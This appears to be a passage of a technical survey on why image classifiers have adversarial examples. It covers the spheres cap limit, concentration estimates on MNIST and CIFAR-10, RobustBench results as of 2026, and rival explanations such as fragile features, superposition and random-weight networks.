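The cap limit applies to every classifier that makes errors, because it depends only on how the data are spread over the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a similar limit could hold for MNIST's handwritten digits by looking for a counterexample, a region that contains 1% of all digits but is far from the rest. They found one, and other researchers have since found such regions in several more image datasets.

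### A halfspace in the space of digits

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in 784 dimensions. Nobody knows the exact probability of a given digit image, so Gilmer and colleagues treated the dataset as a random sample from an unknown distribution. The error set has to be a region that would also contain 1% of new digits. They could not just use 1% of the sample images, because isolated points have practically no probability.

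Gilmer and colleagues searched among halfspaces, the counterpart of caps in the full space. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat cut. They used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and made the cut at right angles to the direction of greatest variance. They placed the cut so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it, then used the test images to estimate the error rate and the average distance. For comparison, they considered a halfspace along a direction of low variance and two trained networks.

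| Error set on MNIST | Error rate μ(E) | Average distance d(E) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace, greatest variance | 1% | 6.59 |
| Standard convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues | 1.4% | about 5.0 |
| Halfspace, low variance | 0.01% | 0.084 |

A limit that holds for every error set must also hold for the high-variance halfspace, so at an error rate of 1% on MNIST the limit can't be lower than 6.59. That is about five times the distance for the standard network, and it is large for MNIST, where a typical digit is only about 9 from an entirely black image. Ordinary training on the spheres produced networks close to the limit, but an ordinary network on MNIST could in principle have the same error rate with its errors much farther away.

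No trained network has this halfspace as its error set. A theorem that assumed something about how classifiers learn might still give a lower limit. Gilmer and colleagues suggest this as future work.

Gilmer and colleagues expected the true average distance from a digit to the nearest error, for the network of Madry and colleagues, to be somewhat smaller than 5.0. It is probably much smaller, because Schott and colleagues reduced this network's accuracy to 35% using changes of Euclidean length 1.5 or less. For the average to be 5.0, the remaining 35% of digits would have to be more than 11 from an error on average, which is farther than a typical digit is from a black image.

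Tests that limit the change to each pixel, the kind of change the network was trained to resist, give better evidence that adversarial training moves errors away. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, attacks raised the network's error rate to only 10.7%. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an undefended deep network with slightly smaller changes, and its error rate was 89.4%.

### Why uneven variance changes the limit

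A sphere has the same variance in every direction, so all halfspaces that contain 1% of it are equally far from a typical point. MNIST, by contrast, has most of its variance in the first 100 principal directions.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved a version of the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions with uneven variance. For Euclidean distance, the most distant error set is a halfspace along the direction of greatest variance. At small error rates, this gives a limit on the average distance to an error of about

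Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))·σ,

where σ is the standard deviation along that direction. On the unit sphere σ is 1/√n in every direction, which gives the cap limit. The dimension matters only through σ. If one direction keeps a fixed share of the total variance as dimensions are added, the limit does not shrink relative to the overall spread of the data.

The difference is large for MNIST. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the variances of the 784 pixels add up to about 53. If the variance were the same in every direction, σ would be about 0.26 and the limit at a 1% error rate would be about 0.6. The standard network's errors are already twice that far away. But the direction of greatest variance has about a tenth of the total, so its σ is about 2.3 and the formula gives a limit of 5.3. The measured value of 6.59 is higher because digits are not normally distributed along this direction.

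The low-variance halfspace's errors are a hundred times rarer than those of the high-variance halfspace but nearly 80 times closer to a typical digit. Digits hardly vary along this direction, so a tiny step along it moves an image past almost all the others. A classifier that depends on such a direction can have errors very close to nearly every image, even if it misclassifies almost no test images. The 0.01% error rate is a rough estimate because it corresponds to a single image in a test set of 10,000.

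### Measuring concentration from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this test into a general method. Instead of the average distance, they used the share of the data that has an error within a fixed distance r, which is μ(E_r) in the earlier notation. They wanted to estimate

h(m, r) = the smallest μ(E_r) among all sets E with μ(E) ≥ m.

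If a classifier's error rate is at least m, at least a share h(m, r) of the data is within distance r of an error. For the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, h(1%, 0.1) is about 46%, the share when the errors form a spherical cap. If h is close to 1 for a dataset, a classifier can be robust only if it makes fewer errors. If h is close to m, the spread of the data places almost no limit on robustness.

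Calculating h directly would require knowing the exact distribution of the images and searching every possible set. Mahloujifar and colleagues instead used a sample of images and searched only simple sets. The error set is everything outside a union of T boxes when changes are limited per pixel, and a union of T balls when they are limited by Euclidean distance.

The sets must be simple because a search through very flexible ones could find a set that is far from the sample but close to new images. The method relies on uniform convergence for both the sets in the family and those sets enlarged by r. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried error sets defined by a neural network, the results on the sample did not carry over well to new images.

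The search for boxes works as follows:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep a share of them from the densest regions.
2. Group these images into T clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Count everything outside the boxes as an error.
4. Adjust the share kept in the first step to find the error set with the fewest images within r, while still containing at least a share m of the data.

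They proved that the smallest value within the family converges to h as T grows, provided the sample grows fast enough, for example in proportion to T⁴. In practice, this guarantee does not cover how close the best set of 10 or 40 boxes comes to the best of all sets, and the clustering procedure may not find the best boxes.

"Empirically Measuring Concentration" looked for an error set on MNIST that was as large as that of the network of Madry and colleagues, but with as few images as possible within reach of it. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, 8.3% of test images were within reach of the set it found, compared with 10.7% for the network. The paper concluded that this network was close to the best possible robustness. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, the figures were 29% for the set it found and 53% for the network, a difference that concentration could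 not explain.

The Euclidean results left even more room for improvement in robustness. On MNIST, attacks using changes of length 1.5 succeeded on 20% of images against the best robust classifier, which came from Schott and colleagues. Mahloujifar and colleagues found an error set about the same size as that classifier's, with only 2.1% of images within that distance. Their unions of balls also did better on MNIST than the halfspace of Gilmer and colleagues, with about 10% of images within a distance of 4.74, compared with 23% for the halfspace.

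### Better searches give lower estimates

Any error set found this way gives only an upper bound on h, because a better search might find a set with fewer images nearby. Prescott and colleagues showed how much this matters by returning to halfspaces. A halfspace enlarged by r is another halfspace, so the share of images it contains is easy to calculate and takes fewer samples to estimate accurately.

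When each pixel can change by only a limited amount, an image's distance to the halfspace's boundary is the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. A good halfspace therefore has high data variance along its direction but a small sum of absolute weights. To search for one, Prescott and colleagues raised the entries of the principal directions to various powers, which shifts weight between large and small entries, and kept the best result.

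The table compares the two methods. The last two columns give the share of test data within the stated distance of the error set.

| Data | Change per coordinate | Required error rate | Boxes (2019) | Halfspaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 784 dimensions | 1.0 | 5% | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
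| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The first row serves as a check, because the exact answer for that distribution is known to be 25.9%. Halfspaces came very close, but boxes missed by more than 60 percentage points. The network of Madry and colleagues therefore appeared to match the limit on MNIST only because the search with boxes was weak. With halfspaces, the share of digits that must be vulnerable is at most about 2%, far below the network's 10.7%.

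Prescott and colleagues divide the difference between an estimate and the true h into three parts. The family of sets being searched may not contain the best set, the sample may not represent the distribution, and the search may miss the best set in the family. A poor family or a poor search can only make the estimate too high. Sampling errors can make it too high or too low, but the CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between random splits of the data.

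The value of h for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 must therefore lie between 5%, the required error rate, and about 6.3%. A classifier can misclassify 5% of the images and have an error within 8/255 of only about another 1%. Concentration alone therefore cannot explain adversarial examples on this dataset at this error rate and with this type of change. Searching more error sets could only lower the 6.3% figure, which would strengthen the conclusion.

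A high estimate would have been much weaker evidence, since it could have resulted from a poor search. The method also cannot measure error rates that are too low to appear in a sample of tens of thousands of images. The main ReLU network on the spheres has an error rate below 3 in 10 million, which would be far too low for it to measure.

### Error sets that a learner might produce

A low h shows that a robust error set exists, but not that any training method can produce a classifier with those errors. A classifier built from a halfspace would have to give the right answer outside the halfspace and a wrong one inside it, which requires knowing every correct label.

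Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with two classes drawn from normal distributions around separate centres. The error set with the fewest points nearby is a halfspace on the side of one class farthest from the other. The points in it are the easiest to classify, and no sensible learner would get all of them wrong and everything else right. Real classifiers make their mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

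Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to error sets that contain many ambiguous images. They used CIFAR-10H, which records how groups of people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They defined an image's label uncertainty as 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. If 70% of people choose the official label and 30% choose one other, the uncertainty is 0.6. Label uncertainty averages less than 0.1 over all test images, but 0.17 to 0.23 over the errors of the best robust networks.

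They estimated that the best possible accuracy under attack at 8/255 is about 82%, given an error rate of 8% and a required average uncertainty of 0.17. Without the uncertainty requirement, their estimate was 90%. The best network at the time had an accuracy of 92% on unaltered images and 66% under attack. Of this 26-point drop, concentration alone accounts for about 2 points and the uncertainty requirement for another 8, leaving 16 that neither explains.

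The 82% figure is less certain than the estimates from halfspaces. Zhang and Evans searched unions of cubes, similar to the boxes that did badly on the normal distribution, using only 5,000 images. A better search might find a more robust error set and raise the limit. The estimate also applies only to classifiers whose errors are about as ambiguous as those of existing networks, because the threshold of 0.17 comes from those networks' errors.

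Ambiguous images also explain only part of the vulnerability to attack in practice. When Zhang and Evans had one robust network abstain on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack and also records any lower accuracy found with other attacks. In April 2026, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8/255 was 73.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the top network using 300 million synthetic images, and it classified 93.7% of unaltered images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June.

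*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher figure of 75.3% for the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists a different attack that reduces it to 73.1%. The accuracy under attack of the network of Madry and colleagues has been similarly corrected, from 47% in the comparison by Mahloujifar and colleagues to 44% on the current leaderboard.

The best accuracy under attack is still about 20 percentage points below the 93.7% that the halfspaces allow at an error rate of 5%, but only about 8 points below the 82% that Zhang and Evans estimated. The second gap is half what it was in 2021. Progress has been slow in recent years. The leaderboard's best entry from 2023 reached 71.1%, and its top entry dates from 2024. Accuracy under attack is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The best network there correctly classifies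 75.2% of unaltered images and 42.7% under attack, according to RobustBench.

The leaderboard also includes a standard network for comparison, which misclassifies 5.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassifies slightly more, 6.3%, but the standard network's accuracy under attack is zero. Two networks with nearly equal error rates can therefore differ greatly in how close their errors are to typical images. On the spheres, by contrast, Gilmer and colleagues found that networks with equal error rates had errors at about the same distance, whatever their design.

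Bunzel found that this pattern is general. Across 186 robust networks in four categories of dataset and attack, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, compared with standard networks of the same or similar design. Current methods thus make image networks more robust but less accurate, whereas a network at the cap limit on the spheres can become more robust only by making fewer errors.

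### Higher resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that these estimates of concentration all come from images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. They used images at higher resolutions to measure a related property, the volume of the region that each class of images occupies. For each class, they fitted a box along its principal directions and expressed the volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values.

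In a dataset of vegetable seed photographs, λ rose from an average of 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The classes therefore fill a rapidly shrinking part of the space as resolution increases. The theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* assumes that each class is spread widely enough for its probability density to stay bounded. With λ = 0.80, the theorem's bound is informative only for changes of about half the full brightness range at a typical pixel, while actual attacks need changes of 1% or less.

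The volumes are rough estimates. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had only 300 original photographs per class, so they made about 100 altered copies of each to have enough points to fit a box. A small volume is not enough for robustness, because the classes must also be well separated.

Attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution increased. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed photographs, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool the network on 90% of images fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400, so the typical change to a pixel became about 2.4 times smaller. On a sphere, the same increase in dimension would make the cap limit 6.25 times smaller at a fixed error rate. The trend for images is in the same direction but weaker, and the theorem does not apply to image data.

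## Whether the spheres explain adversarial examples in image models

People who cite the spheres to explain adversarial examples may mean any of three claims:

- At a given error rate, geometry forces errors to lie close to typical inputs.
- Geometry explains why classifiers make errors at all.
- Real images are spread out in the way that points on a sphere are.

Gilmer and colleagues proved the first claim for the spheres, but their theorem doesn't establish the other two. An objection to one claim therefore doesn't necessarily weaken the others.

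### Errors in random noise

The best evidence from image models does not require knowing how images are distributed. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of photographs. The distribution of noisy copies around one photograph is therefore known exactly, as the data distribution is for the spheres. A noisy copy counts as an error if the network does not give it the original photograph's correct label, so the error set can include any point in the input space, not only natural images.

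Suppose the network's boundary near a photograph is flat and lies at distance d. The errors then fill a halfspace. Noise moves the photograph towards the boundary by a normal amount with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. If a share μ of noisy copies cross the boundary, then

d = σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance d to the nearest error is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A 1% error rate under this noise therefore implies that there is an error more than 20 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a length of only about 0.17.

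The formula for d follows from applying the cap limit to one photograph at a time. The noisy copies lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n around the photograph, and a flat boundary cuts a cap from that sphere. Multiplying the cap limit for a unit sphere, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, by the radius σ√n gives d.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on five networks that classify images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some had ordinary training, some were trained on noisy images, and one had adversarial training. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network had a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. Most images were close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

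Individual images can deviate considerably from the formula's predictions. In one CIFAR-10 example, the predicted distance to an error of a particular class was 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. In an ImageNet example, the predicted distance was 0.246 and the attack found an error at 0.189, but a search that allowed any wrong class found one at 0.024.

### What the noise experiments prove

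For any classifier, the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions implies that the median distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error is at most σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the error rate in noise. The distance equals this limit if the errors fill a halfspace. Ford and colleagues estimated the median from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and all five networks were already close to the limit. Adversarial training increased the distance mainly by reducing the error rate in noise. Gilmer and colleagues found the same pattern on the spheres, but these networks classify real photographs.

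The theorem does not cover the original photograph, where attacks usually start. Consider a classifier that is right within a distance of 5.7 from a CIFAR-10 photograph and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ = 0.1, it misclassifies about 1% of noisy copies. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the photograph itself is 5.7 away. The short distances measured from clean photographs therefore depend on the boundary being nearly flat. This flatness is a property of trained networks, and it fits the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues as well as the geometric one.

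The boundary does not always behave this way. One adversarially trained MNIST network resists small changes to each pixel, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to compare pixels with a threshold, which removes small changes but not large random ones.

The noise experiments also do not explain why networks misclassify noisy images. Training on noise does not solve the problem. A CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The isoperimetric inequality does not explain this failure to generalise, because it takes the error rate as given.

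The connection is still useful for testing defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to work only because they disrupted the attacker's gradients, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. Measuring accuracy in noise would therefore have exposed them without an attack. But the connection does not extend to every kind of image corruption. With a severe change in contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate and the ordinary one 86%.

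### Classes that occupy a tiny part of the input space

An objection to the third claim is that natural images are not spread out like points on a sphere. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are localised, meaning that nearly all of a class lies in a region of exponentially small volume.

The proof considers the region of a ball of radius 1 that a classifier assigns to one label. A point in this region is safe from moves of length ε only if it is at least ε from the region's edge. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that, in n dimensions, removing a rim of width ε leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. For 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the classifier is robust, nearly all of at least one class must lie in the part that remains.

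Two classes could occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes' regions to be more than 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. A classifier that assigns every point within ε of a class's region to that class is then robust.

In their example, one class lies on a sphere within an angle of 0.1 of a fixed point. Its density rises so steeply towards that point that all angles from 0 to 0.1 are equally likely. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut separates the two classes without error. In any high dimension, moves of 0.01 can push only about a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second across the cut. The theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* gives no useful bound here because it requires a limit on the density of each class.

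This objection is strong against claims that no robust classifier can exist, but Gilmer and colleagues did not make that claim. The concentric spheres satisfy both localisation and separation, yet networks trained on them still had errors close to typical points. The two conditions therefore guarantee that a robust classifier exists, but not that training will find it. Pal and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their theorem does not, in general, provide a method for constructing the classifier.

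The cap limit depends instead on how evenly the data are spread over the region they occupy. A sphere's surface has no volume, but its points are spread evenly over it. The halfspaces that Prescott and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 suggest that images are not spread evenly over the region they occupy.

Pal and colleagues also point to human vision. People confuse some handwritten digits, yet they seem very robust to small changes. If digits were spread like points on a high-dimensional sphere, even rare mistakes would have to lie close to most digits. The comparison is suggestive, but people have never been tested the way networks are, because nobody can run a gradient search on a person.

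### Image resolution

If localisation made images safe in practice, attacks should not become easier as classes shrink relative to the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with 192 networks. They combined four network designs, four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and four treatments (no defence, JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training). They used three datasets, one of seeds, one of food, and one of AI-generated pictures, where the task was to identify the generator.

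In the other two datasets, as with the seed photographs, attacks became easier while the classes shrank. For the most robust networks at each resolution, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool them on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures.

These figures describe the change to a typical pixel. The total length of the change grew by a factor of about 2.6 for food, 1.6 for seeds and 1.3 for AI-generated pictures, because a 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many pixel values as a 64 × 64 one. All three datasets fall between two simple cases. If higher resolution only repeated each pixel, an equivalent change would be 6.25 times as long. If the images were spread like points on a sphere, with the same variance per pixel value at every resolution, the cap limit would allow no growth at a fixed error rate.

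The study therefore supports a role for dimension without confirming the spheres explanation. It did not hold error rates fixed, and the networks for larger images were typically more accurate on unaltered images. Under the cap limit, that higher accuracy would allow their errors to be farther away. The number of pixels reaching the network also cannot be the only cause, because the networks based on CLIP resize every image to 224 × 224, yet the mean squared change still fell tenfold on seeds for the undefended ones.

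They also studied targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. They proved that the extra change needed to produce a chosen label becomes negligible in high dimensions if each class has bounded density and each label occupies at least a fixed share of the input space. Their own measurements cast doubt on the first assumption. In the experiments, a targeted attack on seeds needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at the lowest resolution and 2.3 times at the highest. For AI-generated pictures, the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9.

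### Classes that differ only in radius

Bachmann and colleagues objected, about the radially projected training set, that purely radial data are unrepresentative. This objection does not affect the cap limit, because the proof does not use the labels. If the two classes were the northern and southern halves of a single sphere, the same error rate would imply the same limit. The labels do matter for the second claim, because they influence which errors a network learns to make. A ReLU network's difficulty with radius may explain some of its errors on the spheres, but there is little reason to expect the same difficulty with photographs.

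### Predictive but fragile features

A rival account attributes image networks' errors to what the networks learn from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful helps the classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can exploit it to cause errors.

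Ordinary training favors any feature that helps predict the label, even one that a small change to the image can disrupt. On this account, a network is vulnerable because it has learned predictive patterns that people cannot see.

Two experiments support the account. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and built a new training set containing mainly the features it used. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the training image. A new network trained on these adjusted images in the ordinary way was accurate on normal test images and fairly robust. When they built the set with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

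In the second experiment, they changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. For example, an image that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images still did well on unaltered, correctly labelled test images, so the small changes must have contained information about the classes.

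The cap limit can't explain this result because it restricts how far away the errors are, but not where they lie or what they have in common. It also doesn't predict that an attack on one network will often fool another, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to networks learning similar fragile features.

The fragile-features account could also explain why adversarial training usually makes image networks less accurate on unaltered images, since the training would make them stop using useful features.

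The geometric and fragile-feature accounts are still compatible, because a classifier can make errors by relying on fragile features, and those errors can lie close to correctly classified points because of the geometry. The classifier that ignores 62% of the coordinates in 2,000 dimensions relies on one such feature, the sum of the squares of the coordinates it does use. Repeating the second experiment on the spheres would show whether the errors of trained ReLU networks also carry information about the class.

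Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite examples that Nakkiran built without using fragile features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are outside the kind of training that revealed them. According to a summary of the debate in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), fragile features work in supervised learning but do poorly in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, and when transferred to new tasks. This makes them look less like general properties of images, but they still predict labels on normal test images.

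### Superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to how networks store features. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more than m features by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. Each active feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can make many of these small effects add up.

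Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions along random directions. Two directions typically overlap by about 1/√20, or 0.22. An attacker targeting one feature can shift it by about 2.2δ by spreading a change of length δ over the other 99 features. This is more than twice the shift from applying the whole change to the target feature.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks of this size to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Across 30 networks, they varied how often each feature was present, which changed the amount of superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, measured by how much an attack increased the reconstruction error. However, vulnerability dipped where pairs of features shared a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so changing either superposition or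 robustness affected the other.

The evidence from real networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activity better, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But that activity might be easier to reconstruct simply because it varies in fewer directions. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether it causes vulnerability there.

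The superposition explanation does not depend on the sphere account, because it requires no assumption about how the inputs are distributed and does not start from an error rate. It relies on a related fact, that a high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, but applies it to the network's hidden layers. If it is right, it explains why classifiers make errors that an attacker can reach, which the cap limit leaves unexplained.

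### Networks with random weights

Isoperimetry can also make an untrained network fragile. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) proves that when a network's weights are random, a small change to a given input is likely to reverse the sign of the output.

The proof applies isoperimetry to the group of all rotations. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the random weights of the first layer in the opposite way, which does not change their distribution. The network's output on a given input therefore has the same distribution as its output on a randomly rotated copy. If every unit is odd, meaning that negating its input negates its output, then at least half of all rotated copies get an output of zero or more, and at least half get zero or less. Each half is large enough that nearly every rotation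 is close to it, so the original input is probably close to a rotated copy whose output has the opposite sign.

For a fully connected first layer, the change needed is at most τ/√(n − 2) times the length of the input, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), unless the output is exactly zero. At 3,072 dimensions and 95% probability, this is about a fifth of the input's length. Daniely proves a similar result for ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The proofs do not show how to find the change.

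For a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at every position of an image, the rotations act only on the channels at each position, so the number of channels replaces n in the formula. A colour photograph has three channels, so the bound is not useful for an ordinary convolution applied directly to its pixels.

The result does not depend on the sphere account, since it involves no labels, data distribution or error rate, but it is consistent with the cap limit. A random network would misclassify about half the points from any two equally common classes. At that error rate, a typical point on a unit sphere is only about 0.4/√n from the nearest error, even if the errors are placed as far away as possible. The theorem therefore shows that networks can be fragile before training, but not that they must remain so afterwards.

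### A theorist's verdict in 2026

In a July 2026 monograph surveying deep learning theory, Zhao calls the sphere bound "a warning about geometry" and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself. Zhao's reasons are that real images are not uniform on a sphere, that distance between pixel values does not match human perception, and that data may lie near a structured, low-dimensional surface. Zhao ran no experiments, so this is a judgement about existing results. The reasons count against the claim that images share the sphere's geometry, but they do not affect the theorem about noisy images, whose distribution is known.

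Zhao also describes a possible obstacle that is computational rather than geometric. In some learning problems, an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to find, and there is enough data to identify a robust one. But no efficient algorithm in a broad class, those that use only averages over the data, can find the robust classifier. If image classification were such a problem, that could help explain why training fails to find the robust classifiers that localised data allow. The spheres don't have this obstacle, because the quadratic network learned a perfect boundary by ordinary gradient training.
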